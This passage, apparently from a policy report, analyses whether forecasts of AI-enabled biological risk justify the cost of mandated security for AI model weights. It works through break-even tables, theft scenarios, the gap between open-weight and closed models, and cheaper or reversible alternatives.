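Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses language closer to that of risk assessment. Its biological threshold refers to help for attackers that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, so in principle a forecast could show whether a model meets the threshold. But the definition does not specify a probability or a number of deaths.

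### From a probability to a threshold

Righetti estimates that an AI system that coaches people in laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. He concludes that such a system would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and that the rise in probability would move the risk into a more serious category in frameworks like the UK register.

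The first comparison depends on how one reads OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, but sets no minimum probability. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's average, would cost about $21 trillion at his value per death, so it would count as severe harm even if its probability were one in a million. Righetti instead asks whether the average damage per year, counting the many years without an epidemic, is large enough. His test is more useful because it lets a company distinguish a likely catastrophe from a remote one, but OpenAI's definition does not include it.

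The answer is less clear with his reviewers' figures. The table applies his value per death to the difference between their median estimates, and converts the yearly probabilities to the UK register's two-year period.

| | Extra expected deaths a year | Extra damage a year | Probability over two years, without and with the AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 12,000 | $100 billion | 0.3% and 2.1% |
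| All 11 reviewers | 6,000 | $50 billion | 0.2% and 1.2% |
| The 6 experts | 2,000 | $17 billion | 0.4% and 1.2% |

Only Righetti's own estimate reaches $100 billion, and OpenAI's wording, "hundreds of billions", sets a higher threshold. If a company used the number of deaths instead, all three estimates would meet the threshold, since each implies thousands of additional deaths a year. The experts' estimate of 2,000 is the least reliable of the three, because their median forecasts of risk and of deaths came from different people.

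The comparison with the register is sounder. Over two years, all three estimates move from a lower likelihood band to the 1% to 5% band when the AI coach is included. An epidemic with millions of deaths would be near the top of the impact scale either way, so its place on the grid changes only because its likelihood does. But the result depends on the period. Over a single year, the experts' estimate triples from 0.2% to 0.6% but stays in the same band.

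## Whether the forecasts can justify costly weight security

A weight security mandate would cost money every year, and a lower risk of epidemics is one of the benefits that might justify the cost. The argument from biology has four premises:

- AI raises the yearly probability of a large human-caused epidemic.
- Someone who stole a model's weights would cause some of that rise, which would not have happened without the theft.
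- Strong security would prevent much of the theft.
- The harm that security prevents is worth more than the security costs.

The forecasts mainly address whether AI raises biological risk. FRI and Righetti asked their participants what would happen if AI gained certain capabilities, and said little about who would hold the weights. Someone could accept every forecast and still oppose a weight-security mandate because they think the likely thieves have no interest in causing epidemics, or that freely available models are nearly as useful as stolen ones.

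### The evidence that AI raises the risk

Specialists disagree even about whether AI raises biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. The review found four experiments on whether language models help people plan an attack. One gave students language models but had no comparison group that used only the internet. A RAND experiment with 45 participants and an OpenAI experiment with 100 each had such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish the number of participants.

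Experiments this small can easily miss a real effect, and companies have since replaced the models tested. The evidence also comes from a small group of people. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped with all three experiments that compared AI with the internet, and its owner, Rocco Casagrande, later became one of Righetti's six experts.

Companies changed their own assessments soon afterwards. According to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI thought by April 2025 that its models were approaching a high level of biological risk. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold in a trial about acquiring biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that existing models could already guide a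 motivated user. The Active Site trial, in which AI did not raise novices' success at the core tasks, doesn't contradict these findings, because a better plan does not necessarily enable a beginner to carry it out.

Peppin and colleagues also objected that information is only an early stage of an attack, a problem that better models don't resolve. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later stages, and they recommended analysing the whole chain from intention to release. Righetti's six-step model does this, but he had to rely on judgment for several of the steps. Even the number of capable people is uncertain. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates of about 30,000 worldwide, one of them from Righetti's earlier work, while his later model uses 89,000.

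### What a mandate would have to achieve

A break-even calculation shows how much a mandate would have to reduce the risk. Suppose the epidemic kills 100,000 people, the threshold in FRI's 2025 survey. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, so the loss is $875 billion. Suppose also that the mandate costs all developers together $1 billion a year, an illustrative figure. The mandate pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the epidemic by at least about 0.11 percentage points ($1 billion divided by $875 billion).

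That is about a tenth of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% that Williams and colleagues report. It is over a quarter of the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% that Parry and colleagues report for a trial in which AI makes novices five times as successful. A quarter of the participants in that later survey put the total risk below 0.005%. If they are right, a mandate that eliminated the risk would be worth less than $44 million a year.

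The result depends heavily on how much the mandate costs and how many people the epidemic kills. The table shows the fall in yearly risk needed to break even:

| Cost of the mandate per year | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 2.5 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.011 points | 0.0011 points | 0.0005 points |
| $1 billion | 0.11 points | 0.011 points | 0.0046 points |
| $10 billion | 1.1 points | 0.11 points | 0.046 points |

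The first column of deaths understates the mandate's benefit because it assumes 100,000 deaths, the smallest epidemic that FRI's question covers. Righetti's average is 2.5 million. Most of the sources he compared imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million, but much of that comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without those extreme cases, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He also notes that forecasters, especially the subject specialists, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies.

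Righetti's estimates of expected deaths already account for the size of the epidemic. If the AI coach causes 12,000 extra deaths a year, as he estimates, a $1 billion mandate would have to prevent about 1% of that harm to justify its cost. With his six experts' median estimates, which imply 2,000 extra deaths, it would have to prevent about 6%. In a worse scenario he describes, AI also helps people identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. He puts the extra damage at about $440 billion a year, so the mandate would need to prevent only 0.2% of it.

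A national government might reach a different answer, because it would pay for the mandate while most of the lives saved would be abroad. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people in proportion to population would kill about 4,200 Americans, a loss to the United States of about $37 billion. To justify its cost, the mandate would then have to cut the yearly risk by 2.7 points, more than the median expert's entire forecast of 1.5%. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million would kill roughly 100,000 Americans, and the required cut would again be about 0.11 points.

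These figures leave out illness, lost schooling and economic damage, which would make the mandate easier to justify. They also leave out the slowdown in research when fewer staff can work with the weights, which would make it harder. A government with a proper cost estimate could redo the calculation by dividing that estimate by the loss. At 100,000 deaths, each additional $1 billion of yearly cost requires a further 0.11 percentage points of risk reduction.

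### What the safeguard forecast implies

In FRI's summary of the 2025 survey, the question closest to theft is about the safeguard package, which lowered the median expert's forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%.

Theft of the weights would remove the package's protections on the AI model but not its screening of DNA and RNA orders. The added risk therefore depends on how much of the package's risk reduction came from each part. The table uses the two divisions of that reduction invented earlier, both of which fit the published figures. It assumes that the stolen copy reaches everyone who might misuse it and that no other model as good is available.

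| | Screening does most of the work | Protections on AI do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the whole package | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Risk after a theft, with screening still in place | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Rise that the theft causes | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Cut in the yearly chance of theft that would justify $1 billion | Impossible (more than 100 points) | 19 points |

If screening accounts for most of the forecast reduction in risk, a weight-security mandate could not pay for itself by averting an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain. If AI safeguards account for most of the reduction, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of theft from, say, 25% to 6%. FRI's published result fits both cases equally well.

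Policy groups emphasize screening. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the point in the chain where controls have the most leverage, since almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, names two critical choke points, DNA suppliers and safeguards on AI models, and argues that no single measure is enough.

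Screening also protects against people who use free models or no AI at all, which weight security can't do. But governments have not made it universal. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for screening to be required by law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter. The Belfer Center also recommends extending screening to all private-sector orders.

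A stolen model is more dangerous while screening has gaps. With no screening, a theft would add 0.25 points in the table's first case and 0.75 in the second. A government that plans to require screening soon should therefore value weight security by how much risk it would prevent once screening is required, which could be much less than it prevents now.

### The chance of theft

The benefit of a security mandate depends on how much it lowers the chance of theft, so someone has to estimate that chance with and without the mandate. Biologists have no special knowledge of this. Cybersecurity specialists and intelligence officials would be better placed to make the estimate, but Murray and colleagues did not ask their cybersecurity panel for it.

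According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks considered getting estimates of this kind from specialists, professional forecasters, and language models that simulate experts. They thought specialists' judgments were the most valid but noted that there are few specialists. It is still an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much AI helps with one step of a cyberattack, and some participants worried that nobody had shown simulated experts to be accurate. Participants also saw checking any of these estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

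If five companies have models of similar ability and four adopt strong security, a thief can still steal from the fifth. The forecast would therefore have to cover the chance that someone steals any model of that ability. A mandate covering only the largest companies, or only one country, might barely lower that chance.

Break-ins are easier to study than epidemics because a company can hire people to attempt them. If hired teams reached the weights in eight of ten attempts before a security upgrade and two of ten afterwards, that would be direct evidence of how well the upgrade works, and would replace one of the guesses in the argument with a measurement. It would not show how often real thieves try, and a hired team may have less time and fewer methods than an intelligence service.

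### What a thief would do with the model

The people AI would help most with biology probably could not steal a well-protected model. Righetti concentrated on attackers without expertise because stronger attackers are already more likely to succeed. He cites Rose and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that novices have at most a 5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55% to 75%, and Gryphon Scientific, which concluded that states can often engineer viruses. An intelligence service that can break into a leading AI company would therefore gain little biological ability by doing so. A lone novice would gain much more but would have very little chance of getting in.

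Theft by a state would raise the risk of an epidemic mainly if the model then reached other people. The state would have reasons to prevent that, since a leak would end its advantage over rivals and an epidemic could reach its own population. But an official could sell a copy, or another thief could take one from a badly guarded server. Criminals would be more likely than a state to sell a stolen model, and an insider who objected to the company's secrecy might publish it.

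This affects the design of a mandate because keeping out intelligence services is the most expensive part of weight security. In the hypothetical example below, the risk rises by 1.2 percentage points, the increase forecast in the 2025 survey, if a stolen copy reaches people who want to cause an epidemic.

| | Keeping out criminals and insiders | Also keeping out intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
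| Extra cost per year | $100 million | $900 million |
| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | 4 points | 20 points |
| Chance that a stolen copy reaches such people | 50% | 5% |
| Fall in the yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.024 points | 0.012 points |
| Value if the epidemic kills 100,000 people | $210 million | $105 million |
| Value if it kills 2.5 million people | $5.3 billion | $2.6 billion |

Ordinary security is worth more than it costs whether the epidemic kills 100,000 people or 2.5 million. Security against states costs about nine times its benefit at the lower death toll and about a third of its benefit at the higher one. Different assumptions would change these results, but a government should compare costs and benefits separately for each level of security. A single total for the $1 billion package would hide that most of the benefit came from the cheapest tenth of it.

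### What people can already download

Some developers publish their weights, so a stolen model adds risk only through abilities that those open models lack. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That estimate is for general ability, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

If the gap in biology were also four months, and the risk rose once AI reached a certain level and then stayed the same, a theft would bring that rise forward by four months. With the 2025 survey's rise of 1.2 percentage points a year, this would add about 0.4 points of risk, so a $1 billion mandate would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by 29 points to break even, assuming 100,000 deaths. With the later survey's rise of 0.4 points, it would have to cut the chance by 86 points. If the gap were two years, the cut needed under the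 2025 survey would be only about 5 points.

The gap could be longer in biology because developers who publish weights may leave dangerous material out of the training data. Righetti lists this filtering among the promising safeguards and notes that researchers are developing other technical protections for open models. Even if the gap stays at four months, it may matter. If each generation of models makes attackers more capable, a thief who can steal every new model will always have a more capable model than the openly available ones.

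People who expect the gap between closed and open-weight models to protect the public are relying on security to maintain it. A comment on the forum post *AI and Biological Risk* argues that terrorists may not get access to the best closed models and that open-weight models lag behind. But Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, thought it unlikely that anyone could prevent access to open-source versions of these models that lack strong safeguards. If he is right, weight security only delays the danger, and its value depends on what governments do with the extra time.

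Models built for biology also matter. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, warns that general-purpose models could lower the expertise needed to use specialised biological tools by choosing the right tool and helping to run it. Many of these tools are openly available, so a stolen model could make them more useful to a novice, but so could an open-weight model that was good enough to run them. Peppin and colleagues want policy to concentrate on models built or adapted for biology, and a mandate that covered only the largest general-purpose models would miss most of them.

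A weight security mandate would protect only the weights that companies choose to keep private, whereas FRI's safeguard scenario ruled out free versions of the most advanced models. Citing the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in support of a mandate therefore credits it with the benefits of a much more restrictive policy.

### Clancy's cost-benefit model

Clancy's report is a detailed example of how to use forecasts of biological catastrophe in a decision. He asked whether speeding up science is good. Science makes people richer and healthier, but faster progress might also let many more people engineer deadly viruses sooner. He calls the period after they can do so the "time of perils". He used the historical effects of science on income and health to estimate that the benefits of a dollar spent on science are about 70 times those of a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He estimated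 the dangers from forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

He then calculated how bad the time of perils would have to be to outweigh the benefits of faster science. If there is no chance that civilisation ends, faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers kill an extra 0.15% of people every year, or about 12 million. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters', but both are well below that threshold, so he did not need to decide which group to believe.

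Clancy needed to choose between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts once he included the end of civilisation. The experts' forecasts for extinction imply a yearly risk 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of his model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, only someone who valued the future extremely highly would object to faster science. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters but says so only in his final section, so readers can see how the results change if they disagree.

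By the same method, the case for weight security is unsettled. A $1 billion mandate breaks even at 0.11 percentage points for an event that kills 100,000 people, and participants in the same survey gave answers above and below that figure. More forecasts of the same kind would not help much, because those who answered 0.005% and those who answered 1% would still disagree about whether the mandate was worth the cost.

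Whether a forecast justifies a policy also depends heavily on the policy's cost. Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year is about a thousandth of the 12 million that would justify slowing science in Clancy's model. But if theft accounted for a tenth of those 12,000 deaths, a mandate that prevented it would be worth about $10 billion a year. The same forecast could therefore justify a $1 billion mandate but not slowing biological research.

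### Arguments for and against relying on the forecasts

Supporters of using the forecasts can point out that every decision about a mandate assumes some probability. A government that rejects a $1 billion mandate because the biological benefit is too small has judged that the mandate would cut the yearly risk by less than 0.11 percentage points, or by less than 0.005 points if it expects 2.5 million deaths. An official who wrote that number down would have to defend it, and others could show where it was wrong. Righetti similarly thinks that some uncertainty about frontier AI is irreducible, and that a structured estimate at least makes it explicit.

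A government that waits for better forecasts may also act too late to prevent a theft, since AI matched top virologists years before most of FRI's participants expected. A stolen model can't be recovered, whereas companies can later relax security they turn out not to need.

Righetti recommends three safeguards that could reduce the risk without giving up AI's benefits: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, filtering of the training data, and structured access, in which people use a model under the developer's controls. Classifiers and structured access both depend on keeping the weights from being stolen, so on this view some of their benefits should count as benefits of weight security.

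The reduction in biological risk also doesn't have to justify the mandate's full cost, because the same measures would protect against thieves who want to use a model for cyberattacks or to copy a competitor's work. If biology accounted for a quarter of the total benefit, the mandate would need to cut the risk of an epidemic by only about 0.03 points.

Critics can reply that a median of guesses looks more precise than it is, and that anyone can choose whichever guess suits them. An advocate might combine the 1.2-point rise from the 2025 survey with Righetti's 2.5 million deaths, which puts the extra danger from AI at about $260 billion a year. An opponent might combine the 0.4-point rise from the later survey with 100,000 deaths, which gives $3.5 billion. Both would be quoting published figures accurately, yet the first total is 75 times the second. Neither total accounts for the chance of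 theft, and estimates of that could easily differ by another factor of ten.

Combining the factors into a single figure can also make it hard to see which ones are unknown. If officials say that a mandate "saves 3,000 expected lives a year", few readers will ask which factors came from a survey and which from a civil servant's guess about foreign intelligence services. Peppin and colleagues worry that policy will rely on assessments that are not valid in theory or rigorous in method. A calculation that is mostly guesswork could lead to this even if its forecasts are as good as they can be.

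Governments can limit this kind of selection by choosing the forecast, the death toll and the method of averaging before doing the calculation, as scientists register a trial's main outcome in advance. They could also publish results for the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts alongside the median. This would show whether the decision depends on which estimate an official prefers, though it would not make the estimates more accurate.

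The critics' point is stronger for expensive measures than for cheap ones. If a measure would be worth buying even on unfavorable figures, it matters little that advocates could have chosen more favorable ones. At $1 billion a year, whether the measure is worth buying depends on which figures one chooses, so a government can't use the forecasts as a neutral reason to spend the money.

### Decisions the forecasts can support

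The forecasts are good enough to support cheap measures. If an event would kill 100,000 people, a $10 million programme to log access to the weights, reduce the number of copies and hire outsiders to attempt a break-in would need to lower the yearly risk by about 0.001 percentage points to justify its cost. That is about 0.6% of the 0.2% risk that the median forecaster gave after seeing the results of the laboratory trial. Someone who puts the risk at 0.005% might still object, since the programme would have to remove nearly a quarter of it.

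The forecasts can also support measures that governments and companies can reverse, such as extra filters or a security rule that expires after two years unless legislators renew it. If the forecasts are too high, the loss is limited to the money spent so far. Righetti thinks that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and that efforts to prevent tens of thousands of expected deaths a year have to compete for money with work on natural pandemics and global health. He compares targeted safeguards to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

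A staged mandate would suit the conditional forecasts better than a single large one. A government could require ordinary security now and commit to requiring stronger security if, for example, a repeat of the laboratory trial found that a quarter of novices succeeded with AI. Parry and colleagues' participants have already forecast the risk in that case. But AI may pass the trigger before developers can build strong security. Developers could reduce the delay by designing the stronger system and ordering the equipment early, for only part of the full cost.

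The forecasts are also useful for choosing what to study next. Suppose officials think a mandate has a 20% chance of a net gain of $5 billion a year and an 80% chance of a net loss of $1 billion a year. Adopting it now would have an expected gain of $200 million a year. If they could first learn which case was true, they would adopt it only if it was worthwhile, and the expected gain would be $1 billion a year. Research that settled the question would be worth up to $800 million a year, whereas the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

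Another laboratory trial would not settle the question alone, because it can measure only the success rate, not how many people would attempt an attack. In Righetti's model, raising the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10%, with nothing else changed, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who would attempt an attack, to one in a million, leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises them above 100,000. For weight security in particular, running the best open-weight models through the same biology tests as the best closed ones would cost less than another trial and be more useful.

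Justifying a mandate strong enough to keep out intelligence services, or a law against publishing advanced weights, would take better evidence than the current forecasts. Either policy would be expensive or hard to undo, and its benefit depends on what happens after particular people get a particular model. Officials would need an engineering estimate of the mandate's cost and forecasts of theft with and without it. They would also need biosecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the probability of a large epidemic in a given year if somebody posts the weights of the best closed model online, and the probability in the same year if nobody does. Participants would have to know what the free models of the time could do. The difference between each person's two estimates, multiplied by how much the mandate lowers the chance that a theft leads to such a release, would give the risk reduction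 to compare with 0.11 points.
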